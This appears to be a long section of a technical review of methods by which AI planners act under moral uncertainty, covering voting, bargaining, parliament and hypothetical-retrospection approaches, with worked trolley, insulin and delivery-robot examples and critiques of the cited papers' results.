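Ecoffet and Lehman use reinforcement learning to find the votes. Each theory has its own neural network, which receives the state, the credences and the theory's remaining budget, and outputs a vote on every action. The networks control one agent and learn from the same episodes, but each learns to maximize its own theory's total. This makes training a competitive game between the networks, which Ecoffet and Lehman hope will reach an equilibrium.

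### Trolleys on a grid

On Ecoffet and Lehman's grids, the trolley moves one square right at each step and changes track if the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. The researchers trained each variant for 10 million time steps, with X, the number of people on the main track, again between 1 and 10. They then plotted the agent's decision for every combination of 300 credences and 300 values of X, or 90,000 episodes. Because they trained each variant only once, the plots show what behaviour a method can produce, but not how much that behaviour varies between training runs.

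In the classic trolley problem, utilitarianism has X − 1 points at stake and deontology always has 1. Arguably, a small credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify flipping the switch when X is large, and a much greater credence should be necessary when X is close to 1. Variance voting behaved this way. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whatever the value of X, because the episode had only one decision and so there was no benefit to saving votes.

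Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode and gave each theory a single budget of votes for both. The agent did not know the second value of X while it faced the first. This made the first decision somewhat sensitive to stakes. Winning the second dilemma is worth 4.5 points to utilitarianism on average, so it does better to save votes if X is 2 in the first dilemma, where only 1 point is at stake, and to spend them if X is 10, where 9 points are at stake. Even in principle, this solves only part of the problem. Neither theory has a reason to save votes in the second dilemma, so both spend whatever remains, and the stakes again make no difference.

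The double trolley problem tests whether a method can compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people:

| Theory | Push | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks flipping the switch first, but it avoids the worst result for both when X is above 2. Nash voting almost never chose it. The agent pushed the man if utilitarianism had the higher credence and did nothing if deontology did.

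Variance voting did choose the switch when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. The formula shows roughly where. If this is the only decision in an episode and the variance is averaged over X from 1 to 10, the agent flips the switch at these credences in utilitarianism:

| People on the main track | Range of credence |
|---:|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
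| 10 | 0.14 to 0.80 |

Ecoffet and Lehman blame the missing compromise on tactical voting. A theory that only slightly prefers pushing to switching can still spend its entire budget on pushing, and it can predict exactly how its opponent will vote. To test this explanation, they trained each network to play utilitarianism, deontology or an "altered deontology" that scores the three actions −1, −4 and 0, without being told which of these its opponent was playing. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes flipped the switch. This result supports the explanation, but the remedy is awkward because the designer has to invent a theory nobody believes in to make voting between the real ones less tactical.

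### Training that does not settle

Nash voting was often unstable. Its decisions kept changing during training when an episode contained two dilemmas, when the opponents were unknown, and when the agent had to lie to a guard before pushing the man. When Ecoffet and Lehman combined the double trolley with a shared budget for two rounds, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. Variance voting was unstable only in the guard problem, where it oscillated around an equilibrium.

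These instabilities also weaken the evidence from the plots. For unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman looked at the 20 plots they had saved during training and chose the one they judged most representative of the equilibrium. But they print all 20 in an appendix.

The quadratic cost made the problem worse. In the double trolley problem it sometimes produced the compromise when the credences were nearly equal, but Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this to unstable training. The blood example suggests that the cost rule itself may contribute. Under a quadratic cost, a theory uses less of its budget when it spreads votes over several actions than when it concentrates them. To protect *Cross* against both alternatives, the harm-based theory can build a lead of at most √1.5 = 1.22 over each. The duty-based theory needs to lift only one alternative above *Cross*, and it can change that gap by √2 = 1.41.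 *Cross* is therefore safe only if the credence in the harm-based theory exceeds 0.54. Between 0.50 and 0.54, each theory can defeat the other's vote if it predicts that vote correctly, so no fixed pair of votes is stable, and *Ask* can sometimes win.

A better training algorithm may not solve the general problem. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of links between game theory and reinforcement learning, finding an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state is PPAD-hard, so researchers know of no efficient method that works for every such game and doubt that one exists. According to the same survey, an efficient method exists for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players and their strategies may change over time. Nobody appears to have tried this for moral theories.

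Even a stable equilibrium might be undesirable. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but did not test, that a theory could gain by creating situations that make its rivals use up their votes. For example, the harm-based theory might vote for a route past three private gardens so that the duty-based theory spends its voting budget protecting the first two and the robot can trespass in the third. They suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help.

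### Splitting a theory in two

Most moral theories come in many versions, and a theory should not gain influence in a vote by being divided into more of them. This is the problem of theory individuation, and it is why Ecoffet and Lehman multiply each theory's votes, rather than its voting budget, by its credence.

Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and each theory's voting budget equals its credence. Casting n votes uses n² of the budget, and only positive votes count. Utilitarianism can then cast √0.6 = 0.77 votes for flipping the switch, and deontology √0.4 = 0.63 for doing nothing. Flipping the switch wins with 55 per cent of the vote. Now suppose the designer distinguishes two versions of deontology that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2. Together they cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes, and doing nothing wins with 54 per cent.

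If n versions of a theory equally share a total credence of c, together they cast √(nc) votes. Ten versions with a total credence of 0.1 could therefore outvote a single rival with 0.9. If every version instead has a full budget and the program multiplies each version's votes by its credence, the two versions of deontology contribute 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as before the split.

Following the most likely theory has the same defect, but worse. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 0.1 in egoism. Egoism then has the highest credence of any single theory, so she must act selfishly even when all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid it.

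### Drawing a theory at random

Under random dictatorship, the agent draws one theory, with probabilities equal to the credences, and takes the action that theory ranks highest. Each theory's influence is exactly proportional to its credence, and splitting a theory makes no difference. But this method rules out compromise. If one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the agent never takes the second action.

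Ecoffet and Lehman accept that other random rules can produce compromises, but they object to random rules in general. Suppose an action would shut down the internet forever. This is terrible according to theories with a combined credence of 0.999, but a theory that opposes all technology, with a credence of 0.001, favours it. Any random rule that respects proportional say must have some chance of pressing this "doomsday button". Under random dictatorship, the chance is 0.1 per cent in one draw, but 63 per cent over 1,000 draws and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. An agent that draws at every time step would soon make that many draws.

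Drawing once for a whole policy, before deployment, reduces the danger for a single agent. But many teams would deploy agents, and a thousand separate draws carry the same 63 per cent risk. A team would also have to draw again each time it revised its credences.

### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006 that someone unsure which theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's development of the idea, delegates can bargain before they vote, by trading votes across motions or proposing new options. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This gives a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority, whose option might otherwise win.

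In the blood delivery, suppose 60 delegates represent the harm-based theory and 40 the duty-based theory. If they don't bargain, the robot has a 0.6 chance of crossing and a 0.4 chance of taking the detour. The expected score is −4 under the harm-based theory and −6 under the duty-based theory. *Ask* scores −2 and −1, so both groups of delegates gain by voting for it. This holds whenever the credence in the harm-based theory is between 0.1 and 0.8.

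A lottery could still select an option that hardly any delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Imaginary delegates need not notice the deception, as members of a real parliament soon would. In a planner, a designer could train the voting networks with a lottery, stop their learning, and then switch to the plurality rule.

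This version can fail to protect minorities, although Newberry and Ord think it still protects them. Suppose 90 delegates represent the harm-based theory and 10 represent the duty-based theory. Without a deal, the expected scores are −1 and −9. If 20 of the 90 agree to vote for *Ask* in return for the support of all 10 duty delegates, *Cross* gets 70 votes and *Ask* gets 30. A lottery would improve the expected scores to −0.6 and −7.3. Under the plurality rule, *Cross* wins and the duty delegates get nothing for their concession.

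Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that no weighted sum would select. If *Ask* scored −6 on both theories, for example, delegates might settle on it even though *Cross* or *Detour* would have a higher weighted sum at any credence. But a coin toss between *Cross* and *Detour* has an expected score of −5 on each theory, so delegates who care about expected scores would prefer the toss to *Ask*. The argument is therefore strongest for theories on which it is objectionable to leave such matters to chance.

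A parliament that considers each decision separately can choose a sequence of actions that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Considering all of a person's future decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. A planner is in a better position, at least within its model, because a policy settles all the decisions at once.

### Bargaining without a vote

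A planner could also divide resources among theories in proportion to its credence in each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that a donor with a credence of 0.3 in a theory should spend 30 per cent of her money as it recommends. They concede that this gives no guidance when someone must either push a man in front of a trolley or leave him alone. Splitting resources this way can also be disastrous. In one of their examples, blocking one flooded mineshaft would save ten giraffes and blocking the other would save twenty canaries, but dividing the bricks between the shafts would save none of the animals. They conclude that the theories' representatives must take one another's choices into account, and they develop a bargaining approach that allows this.

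Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the standard solution from bargaining theory, weighted by credence. The agent chooses the option that maximizes

Π_i (u_i − d_i)^C_i

Here u_i is the option's expected score on theory i, and d_i is the theory's score at the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice of units doesn't affect which option is chosen. Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't affect it either, because their exponents add up to the original exponent.

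No actual bargaining takes place, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point. One option is each theory's worst score, which is −10 for both in the blood delivery. *Cross* then gains 10 under the harm-based theory and 0 under the duty-based one, *Ask* gains 8 and 9, and *Detour* gains 0 and 10. Only *Ask* has a product of gains above zero. If the robot may randomize, it still always asks when the credence in the harm-based theory is between 0.1 and 0.8. At 0.9, it crosses on half its trips and asks on the other half.

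Another candidate is the expected result of random dictatorship. At a credence of 0.9, this gives the harm-based theory −1 and the duty-based theory −9 if they fail to agree. This weakens the duty-based theory's bargaining position, and the robot crosses on 85 per cent of its trips.

The choice also affects whether unwanted options can change the result. Suppose the list again includes the reckless policy that scores −10 on harm and −100 on duty. If its scores count towards the disagreement point, *Cross* has a product of √(10 × 90) = 30.0 at equal credence and *Ask* has √(8 × 99) = 28.1, so the robot crosses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option beats on all theories. This excludes the reckless policy, so the robot asks again. They add that variance normalization could use the same restriction.

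They consider another problem more serious. Jenny faces two unrelated choices, whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories:

| Combination | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
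| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over both choices together, she lets the two die and donates to prevent extinction, so each theory gets its preferred option in the choice where it has most at stake. If she bargains over each choice separately, she has to toss a coin for each, which gives her a one-in-four chance of the combination that scores −9 on both theories. A planner that bargained at every time step would have the same problem, so it should bargain over whole policies.

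In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

### Putting a vote or a bargain into a planner

An ordinary ballot cannot list every policy, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces the list with the set of all possible occupancy measures, which forms a many-sided solid. A voter's rank for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume taken up by occupancy measures the voter likes less. The Borda winner is the policy with the highest total of these fractions.

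Finding the policy that the largest number of voters rank first is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. For the Borda rule, Alamdari and colleagues find an approximate winner with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. They tested it on a problem with 243 states, in which an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five voters cared about one warehouse, and their rewards had different scales. On the Gini index, where 0 means that all voters did equally well, the Borda policy scored 0.02 and the policy with the highest total reward scored 0.44. The voters had equal weight, so a designer would still have to weight each theory by its credence.

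Alamdari and colleagues also prove that there is always a policy that, for every voter, is at least as good as about 37 per cent of all policies by volume. A designer who imposed several theories as constraints could set each theory's test at this level, and some policy would always pass them all. However, the volume has no moral significance of its own, and it may change if the designer describes the same actions in more detail.

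Bargaining is easier to compute. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the unweighted product as an optimization over occupancy measures. With credences and a disagreement point, and with the product turned into a sum by taking logarithms, the planner's problem becomes:

maximize Σ_i C_i log( Σ_s Σ_a μ(s, a) w_i(s, a) − d_i )

Here w_i(s, a) is the expected value of W_i for taking action a in state s. The constraints are the same as in the linear program for a single theory. The objective is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and standard solvers can find the best policy without training competing learners. The planner must first compute d_i. For random dictatorship, it solves the MDP once for each theory and averages the results, weighted by credence.

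This program uses only expected totals. If the blood robot could not ask, it would cross on half its trips and take the detour on the other half, given equal credence in the two theories and a disagreement point of −10 for both. Every trip would be the worst possible one according to one of the theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see the same flaw in donations, where the method rates dividing a sum between two charities the same as tossing a coin to decide which charity gets all of it.

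Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by calculating the product for each episode and maximizing its average. A policy that gives everything to one side on a coin toss then scores zero, because one side receives nothing in every episode. However, they prove that even approximating the best policy arbitrarily closely is computationally intractable in general. The agent may also have to remember how much each side has already received, so a policy that depends only on the current state can fall far short of the best one.

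## Choosing the policy with the least justified regret

Most of the methods so far reduce each policy to its expected score on each theory. Hansson's hypothetical retrospection instead takes the possible outcomes one at a time. For each, the decision maker asks whether her decision was defensible, given her present values and what she knew when she made it.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend her choice, because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. Someone who takes the apple has no such defence, because she knowingly gave up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the coin toss, without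 requiring anyone to specify how many apples a holiday is worth.

Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people also regret things they could not have foreseen. Kolker and colleagues use the term "negative retrospection" to mean that a decision was flawed given the information available at the time. Hansson advises looking for the likely futures that are hardest to defend. Because the consequences of a decision never end, he suggests following each future until it includes everything morally relevant. A broken rule still counts, even if the outcome is good.

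### Arguments and attacks

Hansson gave no steps for comparing futures, so Kolker and colleagues supplied some. For each possible outcome of each action, their program generates an argument that the action was acceptable, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. It then compares outcomes of different actions. The argument from outcome b₁ of action a₁ attacks the argument from outcome b₂ of action a₂ if, for some moral theory, the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

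1. Did b₂ violate the theory when b₁ did not?
2. Was a₂ more likely than a₁ to violate the theory?

For a utilitarian theory, the questions become whether b₁ has more utility than b₂ and whether a₁ had more expected utility than a₂. An apple is better than nothing, but the coin toss had more expected utility, so there is no attack on the unlucky tosser's outcome. The program adds up the probabilities of each action's outcomes that are not attacked and chooses the action with the highest total.

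The test case is a university library system that is helping a student the night before a test. It could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed, but this would use their data without consent. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 and carries a 0.05 chance that the others find out. If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, the system recommends the book, because doing so has an expected utility of 0.49, compared with 0.3 for not recommending it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.29, so the system does not recommend it.

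Kolker and colleagues then added a rule against misusing data to the version in which only passing has value. Every outcome of recommending breaks the rule, so none escapes attack. Ignoring the book is open to attack only if the student fails, which leaves 0.3 of its outcomes acceptable, and the system ignores the book. (Their pseudocode would leave all of them acceptable, because it cancels two attacks that run in opposite directions between the same pair of outcomes. The choice is the same.)

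The program can also sort utilities into classes, with anything in a higher class immeasurably more valuable than anything in a lower one. This avoids having to decide how many apples a holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues admit that this goes wrong when probabilities are small, because even a remote chance of a holiday in Hawaii would justify giving up a free apple every day for life.

### From single actions to policies

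In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions with what they call a multi-moral Markov decision process. Like an ordinary MDP, it has states, actions and probabilities, and it runs for a fixed number of steps. It replaces the reward with moral considerations, moral theories and a ranking of the theories.

A moral consideration is a type of morally relevant information. It specifies which values the information can take, how to assign a value to each step, how to combine values over an uncertain future, and which values are better. For utility, the values are numbers, and the planner combines them by taking expectations. An absolute ban on stealing needs no numerical penalty, because its values are "true" and "false", and a policy gets "true" if it has any chance of leading to theft.

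A moral theory uses one or more considerations to define when one argument attacks another, although every theory in the paper uses only one. The ranking of theories blocks an attack if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack. The ranking allows ties, which can express either moral uncertainty or a lack of preference, but it cannot include credences.

Each policy π has a set of histories h, the sequences of states and actions it might produce. Its non-acceptability is

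N(π) = Σ_h P(h) · |X(π, h)|

where P(h) is the probability of the history and X(π, h) is the set of unblocked attacks on it. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest N. A score of 0 means that, however things turn out, no theory gives grounds for reproach. The planner considers only deterministic policies, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

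### The insulin case by hand

Hal, the diabetic without insulin, can wait two hours for his delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla. Each death counts as −10.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | −10 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | −10 |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
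| Steal | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

Waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing has −5, so only stealing can attack under the utilitarian theory. The outcome where Hal steals and both people live attacks the two outcomes where he waits and dies. Waiting therefore scores 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84, and stealing scores 0.

If we now add the absolute ban on stealing, with equal rank, waiting attacks all four outcomes of stealing because each includes a theft. The paper's diagram gives stealing a score of 1.0, so Hal should wait. That score counts an outcome once for each theory under which it is attacked, but the printed formula counts every attack. All three outcomes of waiting attack each outcome of stealing, so under the formula stealing scores 3.0.

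Hal waits under either count, but counting every attack can make the result depend on how finely the model describes the outcomes. If the model records which of four drawers held the insulin, "both live" becomes four outcomes, each of which attacks the deaths from waiting. Waiting then scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36, and Hal should steal. The pseudocode prevents this in this example by merging histories that have the same value on every consideration, which also reduces stealing's original score from 3.0 to 2.0. If the model tracked costs, histories that differ only in cost would remain separate.

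Counting once per theory avoids the problem with the drawers, but makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the theories. If she lists two versions of utilitarianism that agree about Hal, waiting scores 1.68 and stealing still scores 1.0, so Hal should steal. Splitting a theory increases its influence, as it does under some of the voting rules.

Ranking the theories makes counting unnecessary. If utilitarianism ranks first, it blocks the attacks based on the ban, so stealing scores 0. If the ban ranks first, waiting scores 0.

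### Near misses count in full

An attack does not depend on how much better the other outcome was. If surviving by theft were worth 0.01 more than surviving by waiting, stealing would also attack the outcome in which Hal waits and lives. Waiting's score would then rise from 0.84 to 1.0, the same as stealing's.

This works against compromises. When outcomes are certain and each theory counts once, a policy's score is the number of theories on which some other policy does better, so the method favours the policy that is best on the most theories, as in plurality voting. In the original blood delivery, *Cross* and *Detour* each score 1, and *Ask* scores 2 because it is best on neither theory. If every attack counts, all three policies score 2, and they also tie under the Borda rule at equal credence.

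Hansson's own procedure is to look for a choice that is morally acceptable from every future viewpoint, which need not be the best choice. The program would be closer to this if the first critical question included a tolerance, so that only a serious shortfall counted as a violation. The designer would have to set that tolerance, as she does for constraints.

### Goals, costs and the search for a policy

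Most machines also have a task to complete. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment system that donates to charity until its owner is bankrupt, which they call a positive moral loop. To prevent this, they define a second model, the multi-moral stochastic shortest path problem, which adds goal states, a cost for every step and a budget. The planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds the budget, then chooses the one with the lowest non-acceptability, breaking ties by lower cost. In the blood delivery, it would choose *Cross* over *Detour* if both were within budget, because crossing is faster.

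A policy in this model can depend on the time as well as the state, so the investment system can donate for a while and then pursue its goal. If it had to act the same way every time it returned to a state, it would either donate forever or, if the budget ruled that out, never donate.

The planner works in two stages. In the first, it searches forward from the starting state, using optimistic estimates to decide where to look. It discards a policy if another policy's expected values are at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. In the second stage, it generates arguments from the histories of the remaining policies.

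The first stage can discard the policy that the second stage would have chosen. Suppose one policy trespasses and does 4 points of harm, another does 5 points without trespassing, and a third doesn't trespass and does either no harm or 12 points, with equal probability. If each theory is counted once, the first two policies score 1 and the third scores 0.5, because nothing can attack the outcome with no harm. The third policy is then the best by the paper's definition. But its expected harm is 6, so the planner discards it in the first stage because the second policy does less expected harm and is equal on duty.

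The pruning arguably improves the result, since the third policy is a gamble with more expected harm and nothing to offset it. But the definition requires minimizing non-acceptability over all affordable policies, and with pruning the planner no longer does this. Kolker and colleagues do warn that some other algorithms find smaller sets of policies, which may leave out the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

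### Adding a policy that loses

Every attack comes from an alternative, so the list of alternatives matters. Suppose the blood robot can choose among three routes. Taking the road causes 2 points of harm in light traffic and 10 in heavy traffic, each with probability 0.5. Taking the lane always causes 2 points of harm and has a 0.6 chance of leading across private land. The shortcut has a gate that is open half the time. If the gate is open, the robot trespasses and does no harm, and if it is locked, the robot turns back and does 10 points of harm.

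| Policy | Expected harm score | Chance of trespass | Score without shortcut | Score with shortcut |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Road | −6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lane | −2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut | −5 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |

In this example, the duty-based theory compares chances of trespass, and each theory counts once. The robot takes the road when there is no shortcut but switches to the lane when the shortcut is added, even though it does not choose the shortcut. The shortcut offers a chance of no harm and has better prospects than the road, so the road is now open to reproach even in light traffic. The same reversal happens if every attack counts. Pruning does not prevent it, because no policy in the table is at least as good as another on both theories. Non-acceptability therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as variance voting and the Borda rule do.

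### What the experiments show

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues expanded Hal's case to 200 minutes in 10-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6 and Carla with probability 0.1. Hal has a 0.2 chance of arrest if he goes to her house. If he gets in, he can leave money before taking the insulin. A large sum covers the cost with probability 0.7 and a small one with probability 0.1. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

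| Theories and printed ranks | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---:|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal first, then Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla first, then Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and ban on stealing equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and ban on uncompensated stealing equal, then Carla | Steal, leaving the large sum | 0.147 |

The 0.109 must come from attacks by Carla's theory. Hal's own theory can't attack the policy of stealing the insulin, because stealing gives him the best prospects of any policy, which is why the score is 0 when his theory ranks first. Carla's expected utility under this policy is −1.1007, which at 10 points per death means that she has about a 0.11 chance of dying. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their definitions rule this out.

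These results also suggest that the program counts an outcome once for each theory that attacks it, as the diagram does. Adding the ban raises the score by 0.128, which equals 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps. This is probably also the chance that he gets as far as taking the insulin. Carla is at risk only in those same outcomes. Counting every attack would have produced a larger increase.

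The ban made Hal wait in the small case but does not stop him from stealing here. In the small case every outcome of stealing includes a theft, whereas here Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can steal. The ban applies to any policy with a chance of theft, but the score counts only the outcomes that include a theft against the policy. A plan to steal therefore scores better the more often it fails. Waiting leaves Hal almost certain to die, and his theory attacks nearly all of the outcomes of waiting.

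The score of 0.147 seems to show that compensation makes the theft easier to defend. The printed ranks also put Carla's theory lower in that run, but this is probably a misprint. If the ranks were correct, Hal's theory would have blocked the attacks from Carla's, and only the thefts that the money failed to cover would count, for a score of 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.038. The reported score is 0.109 + 0.038, so the three theories probably had equal rank, which would make the comparison with 0.237 fair.

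Hal's expected utility when he waits is −10.211, although even certain death should be worth only −10. Stealing improves it by 1.28, which is 10 × 0.128, so a death still seems to lower utility by 10. Both policies appear to lose about another 0.21, which Kolker and colleagues do not explain. This may be a penalty for waiting, since the planner's initial estimates include −0.4 for that action. An equal loss under both policies would not affect the choice.

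Hal's column shows a much lower figure, −18.387, for the two runs with a budget of 18.5. This is almost certainly the expected cost in the wrong column, since neither run included Hal's theory and each step cost 1. In one of these runs, Hal steals despite the ban, and the score is still 0. The budget had already excluded waiting for the delivery, which would take 20 steps and cost 20, so there was no honest policy left to compare with the theft and nothing could attack it.

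### Computing time and rival methods

The expanded problem has 286 combinations of state and time. The planner examined 243 of them (about 85 per cent) in the purely moral runs and 271 (about 95 per cent) in a run with costs, so its estimates saved little work. Each run compared four or eight policies and took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a laptop.

Larger problems would be much harder to solve. A policy with two possible results at each of 20 steps can have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) histories, and the program must compare the histories of different policies. A very large number of policies can also survive pruning. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling histories at random, but haven't tested either. Sampling could miss a rare outcome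 that is hard to defend, the kind Hansson wanted decision makers to look for.

They justify this much computation partly by the faults they find in other methods. Maximizing expected utility puts every outcome on one numerical scale, so if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. Planners that rank rules often assume that each action has a known outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting system accepts only numerical preferences and averages over uncertain outcomes. The constraints of Svegliato and colleagues may rule out every policy, whereas minimizing non-acceptability always leaves at least one to choose.

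The criticism of expected utility also applies to the new planner's utilitarian theory. If that is the only theory, no argument can attack the policy with the highest expected utility, so that policy scores 0. The planner still treats ten injuries as being as bad as a death if the designer assigns utilities that way. Retrospection adds most when theories conflict or when one of them is hard to express in numbers, as with the ban on stealing.

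Kolker and colleagues also think this method makes decisions easier to explain, since an inquiry could reproduce the arguments behind them. Hal's planner could report that stealing is open to reproach if Carla dies, and that waiting is open to reproach if Hal dies. A weighted sum doesn't show which outcomes are hard to defend. However, the number used to choose between stealing and waiting still depends on how the designer lists the theories and the alternatives.

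## Where the verdicts and the credences come from

All of these mechanisms need someone to supply each theory's verdicts and, in most cases, a weight or rank for the theory. The simplest source of verdicts is the designer. Ecoffet and Lehman's method requires a score for every state and action, but they could write their trolley scores by hand because only a few events on their grids matter morally. On a real street, a program would first have to recognize the events that deserve a score, such as an injury, an animal's distress or a broken law. Ecoffet and Lehman expect this to require trained classifiers, and suggest adding moral scores to existing video games as a testing ground.

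Designers can also derive verdicts from demonstrations. The exemplar encoding of virtue ethics does this by permitting only what an exemplar has done. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. However, people's behaviour usually reflects a compromise among their moral views. If a courier rings the bell before crossing the garden, her action doesn't show how a purely harm-based theory would score it. To recover each theory's scores, a designer would need demonstrators who each followed a single theory.

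Language models offer a third source. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) uses a language model trained on everyday moral judgements to score how immoral a game-playing agent's actions are. Each action is written as a short sentence beginning with "I", and any action that scores above a fixed threshold counts as immoral. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) uses four classifiers, for care, fairness, authority and sanctity, each scoring a text between 0 and 1. The four scores are separate verdicts of the kind a planner needs, although they represent values rather than whole theories.

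### Five perspectives from one language model

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, ask a language model to judge from several moral perspectives. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on its task alone. It then fine-tunes the agent with a new reward:

r = −λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_base) + r_shaping

The first term penalizes the new policy π for departing from the original policy π_base, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This stage omits the task's own reward, so the task influences the agent only through π_base, which the agent has already learned. The shaping reward r_shaping encodes the moral verdicts.

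To obtain these verdicts, the program describes the current state in words and lists the available actions. It tells the language model to behave as an agent with a credence of 1 in one "moral cluster" and 0 in the other four. The clusters are consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each cluster, the model returns a number, called a belief, for every action, and the beliefs add up to 1.

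The clusters are very broad. The consequentialist one includes both utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, so the language model has to choose between them. The meaning of a belief is also unclear. A belief of 0.6 in crossing the garden could mean that crossing is much better than the alternatives, or that it is probably better, but only slightly. Because the beliefs always add up to 1, they cannot show that, under a given theory, far more is at stake in one state than in another.

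### Combining the beliefs

Dubey and colleagues combine the five sets of beliefs with a method that Xiao developed in 2019 for merging readings from several sensors. It measures how far apart two perspectives are by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

BJS(m_i, m_k) = H((m_i + m_k)/2) − ½H(m_i) − ½H(m_k)

Here m_i is the list of beliefs from perspective i, and H(m_i) is its entropy, which is zero when all the belief is on one action and highest when every action has the same belief. D_i is the average distance between perspective i and the others, and the weight of perspective i is proportional to e^(H(m_i)) / D_i. The program uses these weights to average the beliefs, then combines the average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for merging independent pieces of evidence. When every belief concerns a single action, this is equivalent to raising each average belief to the fifth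 power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The result for the chosen action is its shaping reward.

Suppose four perspectives favour crossing the garden and the deontological one favours the detour:

| | Cross | Ask | Detour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each of the four perspectives | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Deontological perspective | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Simple average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
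| Weighted average | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Shaping reward | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The deontological perspective has a weight of 1/17, or about 0.06, compared with 0.2 in a simple average. Most of the final confidence comes from Dempster's rule, which would turn even the simple average into a reward of 0.92 for crossing. That step treats the average as five independent pieces of evidence, although all five answers came from the same language model.

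Giving less weight to the source that disagrees is easier to justify for sensors than for moral theories. If four thermometers in a room read 20 degrees and a fifth reads 35, the fifth is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be correct. The method also gives extra influence to duplicates, since listing one of two opposed theories twice raises its combined weight from 1/2 to 4/5. It favours indecision too. With three actions, a perspective with its belief split equally among them gets three times the weight of one with all its belief on a single action, if both are equally far from the rest.

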